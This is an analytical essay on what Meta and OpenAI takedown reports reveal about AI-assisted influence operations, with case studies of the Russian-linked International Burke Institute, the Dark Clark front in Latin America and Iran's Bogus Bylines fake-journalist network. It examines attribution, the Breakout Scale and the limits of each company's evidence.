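# What platform and AI lab takedown reports reveal about AI-assisted influence operations

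## Influence operations and the companies that report on them

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to shape public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Its operators may work for a government, a public relations firm or themselves, and they do much of their work on social media, posing as people and news outlets that do not exist. A technology company that finds such an operation on its service usually closes the accounts. Sometimes it also publishes a takedown report, which describes the network, what it did and who probably ran it.

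Both platforms and AI labs now write these reports. A platform is a service on which operators publish, such as Facebook, X or Telegram. A lab is a company that develops and serves AI models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Labs began reporting once operators started to use generative models, which produce text, images or video on request. Outsiders can rarely observe that use directly. In *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, a working paper on disinformation, François (2019) called the information gap between the platforms and everybody else "immense". There is now a similar gap between the labs and outsiders, which is why much of the public evidence on how operators use AI comes from the companies' own reports.

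### Propaganda, spam and scams

An influence operation differs from ordinary propaganda because it conceals who is behind it. A state broadcaster that praises its government under its own name is making propaganda, while a state that secretly pays for a website posing as a local newspaper abroad is running an influence operation. Operators hide behind personas, which are invented people presented as real, and false fronts, which are invented or disguised institutions, outlets or authors. Some firms run influence operations for paying clients, a trade known as influence for hire.

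Spammers and scammers also use fake accounts, but mostly to make money. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a separate chapter on fraud, which includes a case of about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably as a stock of aged accounts for later use. Accounts used for commercial spam can later be used for political posting. In a collection of essays by investigators for the Carnegie Endowment, Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022) include a case from Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, whose team studied Twitter accounts that had once advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment and then switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. The team hypothesized that a proxy for the Chinese government had bought them.

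Definitions of an influence operation also differ. Three Twitter investigators argued in the same collection that flooding a hashtag with repetitive posts, a classic spam technique, can shape politics as much as a carefully built persona. One of their examples was Venezuela, where rewards encourage people to amplify the government's messages from their real accounts. They treated the resulting volume as equivalent to an influence operation. OpenAI and Meta both define influence operations by deception, which would exclude this case because the participants hide nothing.

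François proposed sorting such cases by actor, behaviour and content. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign. Behaviour covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, from automated accounts to paid engagement. Content is the material itself, such as a doctored photograph or a false medical claim. In François's view, the American public debate had focused on actors, while governments worried most about content and technology companies focused on behaviour.

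Meta's policy is the clearest example of a company acting on behaviour rather than content. Meta uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for networks of accounts, Pages and groups that work together behind false identities to mislead people, and it removes these networks whatever they post. François gives an example from March 2019, when Facebook took down 200 Pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines, saying that the operators had coordinated and used fake accounts. Later analysis also found hate speech and manipulated pictures of politicians in wheelchairs, but the removal did not depend on either.

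This matters for AI because a model mainly changes content. It can make a post more fluent, or produce a thousand posts cheaply, without changing how the accounts act. Investigators can therefore look for two kinds of evidence. An AI artefact is a trace in the published content that shows a model made it, such as a visual glitch or a habit of style. A behavioural signal comes from how accounts act, such as shared timing, devices, payments or posting patterns. Better models will probably leave fewer artefacts, but they don't by themselves remove behavioural signals such as a hundred accounts sharing a device.

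### From lead to publication

A takedown starts with a lead, which may come from a company's automated detection, its own staff, another company, a journalist or a researcher. Meta credits one of its 2026 removals to information from OpenAI, and several others to its own investigations.

Investigators then work outwards from the first suspicious accounts to the rest of the network, which can be laborious. In August 2019, Twitter released data on 940 accounts and 3.6 million tweets. The ASPI team ran repeated rounds of data mining on it, reading closely after each round to decide what to search for next, and mapped the links between accounts. It then found that the accounts' claimed locations varied widely, but their posting hours matched the working day in Beijing.

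The next step is attribution, which means judging who ran the operation and how certain that judgement is. Twitter had noted that some of the accounts used unblocked internet addresses in mainland China, where the government blocks Twitter for ordinary users. Together with the posting hours, this is decent evidence that the operation was run from China with some kind of official tolerance, but it does not show which office ran it or who paid for it. Investigators usually need evidence from outside the posts to establish that. In a later ASPI study of videos about Xinjiang, the team claimed high confidence only after an analyst found tender documents that tied the company behind the YouTube channels to the regional government.

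Such documents are rare. The Twitter investigators listed the usual obstacles to attribution: organisers coordinate where the platform cannot see them, buy likes and followers from a changing set of vendors in many countries, and sometimes operate in bursts too short to leave much evidence. They concluded that stopping the abuse should not wait for a confident attribution. But Jackson and colleagues warn that a mistake can silence real people or lead a government to impose sanctions on false grounds. This risk is one reason the reports use hedged wording. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts "likely originating from China", and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says its accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. Meta tends to write that it found "links to" individuals in a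 country, which leaves open who gave the orders.

A platform removes an influence operation by deleting its accounts, Pages and advertisements, then watches for attempts to return. An AI lab bans the users from its models. The ban does not remove what they have already posted, and deleting a Facebook account does not stop its owner from using a chatbot, so the companies share information with one another. They also publish reports, often with examples of the posts, and Meta releases technical indicators, such as web domains, that other investigators can search for.

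### What each company can see

An AI lab sees an operator's prompts, the model's outputs and the login data, so it can catch preparations that no reader would notice. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI found operators debugging the code of a Telegram bot that they used to post political comments. Prompts can also reveal the language the operators work in and what they are trying to conceal.

AI labs do not see who reads their models' output. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) says that the company does not always know how people distribute what its models produce. Investigators can learn some of this through output matching, which means comparing text the model produced for a user with text that later appeared online. The method works best when operators paste the output unchanged into a public post, and it would fail if they edited the text heavily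 or shared it only in a private chat group.

Labs also have difficulty judging a user's intent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that most users make innocently but a few make as part of an operation. One lab's log doesn't show everything an operator does with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese operator used more than one model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the developer seeing, so this use leaves no log at a lab.

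A platform has nearly the reverse view. It sees accounts, the devices and connections behind them, how many followers they gathered, and what the operators spent on advertising and in which currency. A typical entry in Meta's report gives the number of removed accounts and Pages, their followers and the ad spending. Follower counts give some indication of the potential audience but very little of whether anybody was persuaded. The platform usually cannot tell which model made a post. Meta found some generative AI in every network in its August 2026 report, but where it describes an Israeli operation that generated comments automatically, it refers only to "one AI-platform's API" and doesn't name the AI platform. Meta also sees only what happens on its own services, while many of the same operators were active on TikTok, X or Telegram.

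Google and Microsoft can each see some prompts and some posts. Google develops the Gemini models and owns YouTube and a large advertising business, while Microsoft offers the Copilot assistant and owns LinkedIn. Either could in principle connect a prompt with the resulting post if the operator used both the company's AI and its platform. Meta is in a similar position because it also develops models. Its August report analyses prompts to its assistant, Meta AI, but these concern hacking. The chapter on influence operations is based on behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis.

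### The reports since 2017

Facebook (now Meta) published a white paper on information operations in April 2017. François calls it the first in-depth acknowledgement of the problem by a large platform. In it, the company explained that its security staff had to look beyond hacking, spam and financial scams to attempts to manipulate civic debate. Meta's (2026) list of disruptions begins in September 2017. The company announced cases individually at first, moved to monthly summaries in 2020 and quarterly reports in 2022, and has published about twice a year since December 2025. Its "second half" report of August 2026 mainly covers the first half of the year.

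That report also gives running totals. Since public reporting began, Meta has removed 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. Networks have come from 81 countries and targeted at least 135, most often the United States, followed by Ukraine and France. Meta puts the overall number of networks in the "hundreds", so the three leading countries account for about half at most. The totals count the networks Meta found, whatever their size, so they don't measure how much each country posted.

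OpenAI began public threat reporting in February 2024 and issued its first report on influence operations on 30 May of that year. Goldstein and DiResta (2024), in *Propagandists are using AI too*, described it as a first in the company's history. It covered five operations from the preceding three months:

- Bad Grammar, a previously unreported Russian operation, posted short political comments on Telegram, aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States.
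- Doppelganger, also Russian, generated comments in five languages for X and the humour site 9GAG, and translated and edited articles for its websites.
- Spamouflage, a Chinese network, used the models to research social media activity, write posts in several languages and debug code.
- The International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian operation, generated and translated long articles for a website.
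- Zero Zeno was OpenAI's nickname for activity by STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, which produced articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and its own sites.

All five operations mixed AI output with older material, such as text written by people or memes copied from elsewhere. Some operators carelessly published the model's refusal messages along with their posts. OpenAI found no meaningful increase in the operations' audiences from the use of its services.

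OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, including some involved in scams and hacking, according to Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. It has no fixed publication schedule. In 2026 it published reports in February, June and August, then released *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October. Anthropic also publishes irregularly. It described an influence-for-hire operation in April 2025 and issued a threat report in September 2026, which DiResta (2026) draws on in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*. Google has for years listed the channels it removes in a quarterly bulletin, and Microsoft publishes its broadest survey of threats annually.

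### The Breakout Scale

To say how far an operation got, OpenAI uses a scale that predates its reports. Ben Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, set out to compare operations using only evidence that outsiders can observe and check while events are still unfolding. The scale has six categories:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
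2. It either reaches several platforms but stays in one community, or reaches several communities on a single platform.
3. It spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities, but remains on social media.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

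The categories measure different things. The lowest three measure spread within social media, while Categories Four and Five depend on who picked the material up, so one candidate who carelessly picks it up could raise an otherwise obscure operation to Category Five. A call for violence gets the top rating even if few people see it. In its 2024 report, OpenAI rated none of the five operations above Category Two. It did not give its first ratings of Four and Five until October 2026, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

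Nimmo is now a principal investigator at OpenAI and previously worked at the research group DFRLab, the analysis firm Graphika and Meta, according to the biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025). OpenAI therefore grades operations that used its own product on a scale that one of its investigators devised. This is less troubling because the grades depend on where the operations' posts spread, not on private data, so outsiders can dispute them, at least when the report names enough of the posts.

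More fundamentally, the scale does not measure persuasion. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents this as an advantage, because analysts can estimate impact without detecting changes in people's behaviour. But the scale works less well for operations not aimed at a mass audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, makes this objection and cites Anthropic's April 2025 report, in which the company called for additional measures for operations that build relationships and become part of communities. A persona that spends a year winning the trust of forty people in one group, for example, would rate only Category One on the Breakout Scale.

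## The International Burke Institute, seen by OpenAI and by Meta

In August 2026, OpenAI and Meta both reported on a Russian network that promoted a supposed Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts used to generate posts about it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers 24 accounts and Pages that the company removed from Facebook and Instagram after OpenAI shared information. The two reports overlap less than one might expect and leave some of the most basic questions about the institute unanswered.

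### An index and its borrowed experts

The institute's website, registered in February 2025, gave a mailing address in Tel Aviv and presented the institute as an "expert community". It listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also had research articles, country reports and its own Burke Sovereignty Index.

The index is meant to measure how far a state can make its own decisions, carry them out and bear the consequences. *The Burke Index* (2026), a piece by an outside contributor in International Business Times, says it covers political, economic, technological, informational, cultural, cognitive and military sovereignty, with seven indicators for each. Britain gets about 77 out of 100 for political sovereignty in Foreign Policy Blogs' *Greece vs. England* (2026). Such an index is not absurd on its face, since plenty of real institutes publish composite indices and it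 is reasonable to think that a country with a single supplier for something vital is less independent than it looks. But whoever builds one has a lot of freedom in choosing what to count, and few readers will check. *The Sovereignty Gap* (2026), a preprint that introduces the index to academics, concedes that its scores are "heuristic estimates" and that no outsider has replicated its pilot scores.

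OpenAI found that the operators used the index to praise Russia and denigrate Western countries. Many of the website's country reports attacked governments that had criticised Russia's war on Ukraine. One compared France under Emmanuel Macron to a safe whose contents were being sold off. At least some of the slant came from the commentary rather than the scores. In a passage OpenAI quotes, the institute ranks the United States first in the world, then accuses Donald Trump of giving up some of the country's autonomy on a visit to Beijing.

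OpenAI reviewed a sample of 36 research articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 were copies of texts published elsewhere. Some were years old, and the site credited some to the wrong author. Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford, wrote an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor that the site credited to a professor at Nottingham. The site also credited a Migration Policy Institute article to Kate Howell, a food scientist in Australia.

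OpenAI infers that the operators wanted genuine scholarship on the site but also wanted to obscure where it came from. In the Howell case, a mix-up between two people named Kate is about as plausible, since one of the article's real authors is Kate Hooper. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the site switched the credit to Hooper after OpenAI published its report. It also describes all 34 copies as misattributed, a broader claim than OpenAI made.

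Several of the supposed experts did not know they were on the list. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University whose genuine work the site offered for download, told Fortune that she had no association with the institute and found the situation "really disturbing". The list also included Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, who had both died before the institute existed. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* counts at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, on the site, none of whom had heard of it. The site also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

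These denials are good evidence of deception, and they don't depend on either company's private data. But they don't show whether Russia was involved, because a vain or careless institute with no foreign backing could also pad its list of experts.

The institute denied everything. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it said it published original research and kept an open library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". The Samad and Howell pages contradict the claim about attribution. The institute also called Israel a natural setting for independent thought. Brandt points out that the statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial, and that the institute names no founder or leader.

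### What the operators asked ChatGPT to do

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for posts in English and told the model to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. This may well have hidden their origin from readers, who saw only the finished posts, but it could not hide it from OpenAI, which had the instruction in its records.

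OpenAI says its investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and then widened. It identified the operators' posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, apparently by matching them to its models' output. Some of the accounts used the institute's name and logo. Others appeared to belong to ordinary people but did little except share the institute's articles. On Substack, the operators also generated replies to real users on a range of topics, usually ending with a request to follow the institute.

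Some of the work had little to do with the institute. One operator generated German posts for a Telegram channel named "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which routinely criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. The summaries may have been for a supervisor or a client, though OpenAI doesn't speculate about this.

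The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. Some were copied, and a speaker of a Slavic language seems to have drafted others and then put them through machine translation. The best clue is an article on Germany that refers to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of the Social Democrats, the liberals and the Greens the "traffic-light coalition", after the parties' colours of red, yellow and green. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and an English or German speaker would be unlikely to use it. The mistake alone can't show which of these languages the writer spoke. It also suggests that the operators took more care to disguise their social media posts than to edit the website those posts promoted.

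OpenAI's report says only that the operators used ChatGPT for promotion, but press coverage sometimes described a broader role. Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* says ChatGPT drafted articles, and the summary above Brandt's piece says the operators used it to build the whole institute, including its papers and index.

OpenAI can only rule out its own models, though. Meta lists research articles among the kinds of AI-generated material that supported the network's personas. Neither report establishes whether any of those articles were on the institute's website, but if some were, another company's model or an open-weight model must have produced them.

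### What Meta found after the tip

Meta found the network after reviewing information from OpenAI. Neither company has published what the tip contained or when OpenAI sent it, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention the tip. OpenAI had found some of the posts on Facebook, so it could have been as simple as a few account names.

From there, Meta identified 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. About 200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and about 200 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators had spent around $6,400 on advertising, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta does not explain why they paid in quetzales. They may have bought or rented someone else's advertising account, but that is a guess.

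The largest addition in Meta's report to what OpenAI described is the Instagram accounts. The operators invented analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees, and used AI to make profile photos of them and videos of them talking to the camera. Meta calls these "full-stack synthetic personas". OpenAI doesn't mention Instagram or any videos, and the images it describes are logos and a profile picture for Telegram channels. The operators therefore probably made the faces and videos with another company's tool, which Meta does not name.

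Meta also reports that the operators placed fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. OpenAI described a different tactic, in which the institute's own site put real papers under false names. Meta doesn't identify the papers or the hosts. *The Sovereignty Gap* has been on an academic preprint site since May 2026, but neither report mentions it. It could be the sincere work of someone who took the index seriously.

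The two reports suggest different audiences. Meta names France as the primary target. OpenAI saw mostly English posts, plus German ones for Telegram, and its report mentions France mainly as a subject of the institute's criticism and of some Telegram channels. Each company could be right about the part of the operation it saw. Meta also found activity on TikTok and YouTube, while only OpenAI mentions LinkedIn and Substack. Together the reports place the network on eight services, but neither company lists more than six.

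Both companies trace the operators to Russia, in their usual hedged wording. Meta started from OpenAI's lead, so the two findings are not independent. Meta's agreement still adds some support, because Meta could examine accounts and payments that OpenAI could not see. Neither company says which organisation ran the network or paid for it. Meta names the Russian companies behind several other networks in the same report, so it probably lacked the evidence to do so here.

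The tip also qualifies Meta's broader claim, based on the networks in its report, that behavioural detection still works against operators who use AI. Such methods presumably mapped the accounts in this case, but the lead came from a company that could read the prompts. A network with a few hundred followers is easy to overlook, and Meta might not have found it for some time on its own. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, draws a similar lesson and argues that AI labs should publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies do.

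### How many people it reached

The institute drew little attention on most services. OpenAI found that typical posts got few views and that the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. On Meta's services, the operators spent at least $16 on advertising for every follower they ended up with. That is a poor return if they wanted followers, but Meta does not say how many people saw the ads, which could be many more than followed the accounts.

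Telegram was the exception, with the operation's channels there generally having between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. Ynetnews, citing the German magazine Der Spiegel, reported that Lahme Ente had about 20,000. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale because it had spread over several platforms and showed some signs of reaching authentic audiences.

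I'd read the Telegram figures cautiously. Channels can buy followers, and only some of these channels posted about the institute, and only sometimes, so most of this audience had subscribed to something else. ChatGPT's contribution to the channels was also small. As far as OpenAI describes it, the operators used the model to write posts for Lahme Ente and otherwise to make logos and summaries. The institute itself, which took by far the most work, seems to have had a tiny following.

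OpenAI thinks the institute the operators had built matters more than the audience they reached. An institute with a year of publications could be useful later, for example as a source for a journalist in a hurry. This is reasonable, but it is a prediction about what the operators might have done next.

### The people in Israel

OpenAI found online traces suggesting that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in articles they submitted for publication. It said it could not determine how these people, the institute and the operators in Russia were related.

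At least one writer, Avraham, has openly claimed a connection to the institute. In *Behind the rhetoric of sovereignty*, an opinion piece for the Jewish News Syndicate, Avraham writes as "an expert of the International Burke Institute" and announces the coming launch of the index. The Jewish Exponent also published the piece, as *Behind the Rhetoric of Sovereignty*. Avraham wrote the Foreign Policy Blogs comparison of Greece and Britain too, five months before OpenAI's report. Neither text mentions Russia, and there is no evidence that Avraham knew of the operators there. People can work for a front without knowing who is behind it, as locals apparently did at a Russian-run research centre that OpenAI exposed in October 2026.

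Meta and OpenAI differ on whether the operators created the institute. Meta says the operation's central tactic was "the creation and backstopping of a fabricated think tank", which means the operators invented the institute. OpenAI places the institute at the apparent core of the operation but leaves open who was behind it. Meta may have had better evidence, but it did not publish any on this point. Ynetnews is more cautious than Meta, saying the findings do not conclusively prove that Moscow created and controlled the entire organisation. It also cites a Der Spiegel report that online evidence links the institute to Dor Moriah, an Israeli charity with alleged ties to the Russian Foreign Ministry. Neither the institute nor the charity answered Der Spiegel's requests for comment.

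Who created the institute also affects the reach rating. If the operators in Russia did, then the opinion pieces spread their index beyond social media to edited publications, and one could argue for Category Four, which requires amplification by mainstream media. If a genuine Israeli group created it and the operators only promoted it, the pieces look more like ordinary advocacy.

Leaked documents show that Russian operators at least considered such a project. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* (Blau, 2026) describes a proposal by the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that runs influence operations, to found a research institute in Haifa. The company thought its propaganda lacked a "legitimate information source" that the media could quote. Israeli citizens with degrees in subjects such as politics and economics were to found and run the institute,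 which would publish dozens of papers, studies and videos a month. The budget for the first six months was about $125,000, including salaries for three Israeli founders. The documents do not indicate that anyone set up the institute, and no source connects the plan with the Burke Institute. The similarity makes it more believable that the Burke Institute is Russian-made, but does not establish who founded it.

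The institute, whoever founded it, kept operating after the takedowns. Its website was still online and adding material when Brandt wrote, about a week after OpenAI's report. International Business Times published its approving article, which linked to the index, on 14 September.

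## Russian and Iranian false fronts exposed in October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported on two more operations that used false fronts, a Russian one it named Dark Clark and an Iranian one it named Bogus Bylines. Dark Clark employed real researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, while Bogus Bylines placed articles under the names of invented journalists. Both rated higher on the Breakout Scale than the International Burke Institute, which OpenAI had exposed in August. But the Russian operators seem to have done little of their campaigning with ChatGPT. They mainly used it to write reports to a superior. Those reports are a large part of the evidence about the operation, and they were not always true.

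### The Social Research Center

The Social Research Center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Its supposed leader was Mia Clark, the persona after whom OpenAI named the operation. Under that name, the operators hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work.

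OpenAI thinks the Russians probably ran the centre, rather than working for it or watching it. Johnson says the operators' reports discussed employees' wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing, which an outside observer would have little reason to write about. It is harder to tell from chat records what the employees knew. OpenAI says the available evidence indicates that they were unaware of the Russian connection and did their research in good faith, but this doesn't rule out that one or two had suspicions.

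The centre published more than 60 articles, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026). Many contained original research, whereas the Burke Institute had mostly copied other people's work. OpenAI called the centre the most complex attempt to run a front identity that the company had disrupted.

The purpose of all this research is unclear. Most of the operation's activity seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of it to influence politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia, but articles about the Indian diaspora serve neither aim. Johnson describes the centre as a means of seeding propaganda in news reporting, but the best-documented forgeries purported to come from education officials, a consul and a water company employee rather than the centre. The operators may have wanted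 a respectable institution with local contacts that they could use later, or they may have valued the research itself.

### Reports to a superior

The operators appeared to be in Russia, wrote their prompts mainly in Russian and connected through VPNs. They used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and also to translate and edit material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI saw them use its models to create campaign content in only a minority of cases, for example to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these fakes later circulated online.

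*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) had already described a Chinese user who wrote status reports with ChatGPT. Such reports are very useful to investigators because they may describe the whole campaign, including emails and payments that had nothing to do with AI, while output matching only catches what somebody posted. A lab could therefore learn a lot about an operation that used its product mostly for office work. It could also connect known incidents to Russia, since the operators' updates to their bosses shed light on campaigns not previously attributed to Russia, as Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

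According to OpenAI, the two operations worked much like elaborate ones from before generative AI, except that the operators used models to save effort on some tasks.

### Forgeries in Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia

One of the forgeries in Ecuador was a TikTok video that falsely accused the government of using shell companies to recruit Ecuadorians for the Ukrainian side of the war. The fact-checking outlet Lupa Media reported on the video in March 2026. The operators also spread fake audio clips in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. Antoniuk mentions only scripts as ChatGPT's contribution to the clips, so the voices may well have come from another tool.

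The subject was sensitive in Ecuador. In November, families of Ecuadorians recruited for the war demanded to know where their relatives were and alleged deceptive job offers at the Russian embassy in Quito, according to Teleamazonas' *Familias de ecuatorianos reclutados para la guerra entre Rusia y Ucrania* (2026). Their accusation against Russia is close to the one the video made against Ukraine's side.

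A fact-check is decent evidence that a video spread far enough for journalists to notice it, but it doesn't show that many people believed it. The clearest government response in Ecuador was to a different forgery. According to BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, schools received forged directives, purportedly from the education authorities, to organise an oath of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the US private military company Blackwater. Some schools held the ceremony. The regional press treated it as a scandal, and the education minister condemned it.

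BlackSeaNews took this account from another news site and overstates OpenAI's findings elsewhere, so the details may not be exact. But the method is clear enough and doesn't require an audience on social media. If a few head teachers obey a forged instruction, the result is a real event that newspapers can report accurately without knowing who arranged it.

The operators said they had done much the same in Peru in May 2026. They emailed schools from an address that purported to belong to Lima's regional education directorate, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Lautman points out that Moscow has for decades used Bandera to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Bandera's name also evokes old tensions between Ukrainians and Poles. BlackSeaNews adds that the emails used a made-up "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity"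 as a pretext, and that the fraud was discovered only two months later, after the Ukrainian embassy inquired and Peru's education ministry issued a warning.

In Bolivia, the operators instead spread a rumour through an audio clip released during anti-government protests in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government publicly denied this.

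### What OpenAI confirmed and what the operators claimed

OpenAI warned that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", because they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. According to BlackSeaNews, they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could pass off as their own work. That request is stronger evidence of exaggeration than any mismatch between the reports and the news, which might be an honest mistake.

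The report writers' motive was presumably to keep their jobs or funding, and a superior in Russia would struggle to check who had painted a slogan on a wall in Buenos Aires. The reports may also have left out failures, which would make them a poor guide even to how often the operators tried something.

When operators claim to have planted a story, OpenAI has to check whether the story appeared, which is usually easy, and whether the operators were responsible. In the Peruvian case, OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The ministry's warning, if BlackSeaNews reported it correctly, is separate evidence that schools received forged emails. It is less certain how many schools complied. According to Lautman, the operators themselves reported that some schools held the events and sent back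 photographs.

Responsibility is harder to establish. Where ChatGPT wrote the forged document or the script, OpenAI has the draft, which is very strong evidence. But in most cases OpenAI did not see campaign content, so the link to the operators may rest largely on what they reported to their superior. The timing of those reports could help. For instance, if the operators described the Peruvian emails as forgeries before the embassy's inquiry, it would be hard to explain how they knew unless they or close colleagues had sent them. A report written after the news coverage would be much weaker evidence.

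The operators also claimed credit for some fabricated stories that are weaker evidence of their reach. BlackSeaNews mentions a story about the sale of a Brazilian influencer to Ukraine and rumours of limits on cash withdrawals in Bolivia. Because they readily took credit for other people's successes, these stories shouldn't count towards the operation's record without other evidence that the operators were involved.

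### The Category Five rating

Despite these exaggerations, OpenAI rated Dark Clark as Category Five on the Breakout Scale, its first rating at that level. Johnson links the high rating to the fact-checks and official denials, which tend to follow once a story is too prominent for the authorities to ignore.

The scale's definition requires amplification by high-profile people, and the Polish politician's reaction probably comes closest. A minister who denies a rumour also draws more attention to it, though it seems odd to credit an operation for being contradicted. One could even argue for Category Six, because schools held a ceremony in response to a forged directive, which is the kind of concrete action that category covers, though a fairly minor one.

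The rating depends mostly on events that outsiders can check, such as press coverage and public denials, so readers don't need to trust the operators much. They do need to trust OpenAI's judgement that the operators caused those events. The rating also provides almost no evidence about AI's role. A person can forge an email to a school without a model, and this forgery spread because people believed it came from the education authorities.

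### The link to Prigozhin's former network

OpenAI pointed to possible connections between Dark Clark and Politology, an influence network also known as La Compania, but did not attribute Dark Clark to a particular organisation or Russian agency. Politology grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late Russian oligarch who led the Wagner mercenary group.

Lautman summarises others' findings about Politology. In February 2026, Forbidden Stories, a consortium of investigative journalists, and its partners reported that, according to leaked documents, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken over the network. They identified more than 60 Russian operatives, who recruited journalists, paid local media to publish stories and worked with politicians in Africa and Latin America. In July, the investigators INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology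 paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. The invoices were tied to its coordinator in the Central African Republic.

Politology is a plausible candidate because it works in the right region and uses the right product. But the July investigation did not establish whether the subscriptions were connected to Dark Clark. OpenAI can test this better than the outside investigators because it can see the accounts.

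The operators' prompts and reports provide more direct evidence. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation, according to Johnson. Employees might do this to follow press coverage of their own network, but a competitor or a contractor hoping for work might also ask about Politology. The operators also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including graffiti in Buenos Aires against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and a fabricated story that he had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs.

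If true, those claims would tie Dark Clark closely to Politology, but the operators could equally be taking credit for other people's work again. The attribution is therefore uncertain for the same reason as the impact claims. Lautman calls the connection possible and notes that OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both. BlackSeaNews goes further than OpenAI did and states that Politology ran the campaign.

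### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries. They prompted ChatGPT, mainly in Persian, to refine long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft emails pitching the articles to editors. OpenAI found that roughly a dozen small to medium-sized outlets had published or syndicated almost 100 articles under the seven names. The outlets mostly covered international affairs.

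The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They became more frequent after war broke out between the two countries in 2026.

One of the journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. X's transparency information showed that his X account connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram's transparency information placed his Instagram account in Iran. These behavioural signals did not come from OpenAI's private data, so an editor who looked up the author might have noticed them if the platforms were already displaying this information when the pitch arrived.

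OpenAI did not name the outlets, but Bot Mutiny reports that NPR identified two: the UK-based Middle East Monitor, which did not respond to NPR, and the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Daily Kos staff do not review community posts before publication, so a post there doesn't show that the operators fooled an editor. The total of about a hundred articles also includes syndicated ones, so one accepted pitch could account for several. It is unclear how many of the articles an editor read and accepted.

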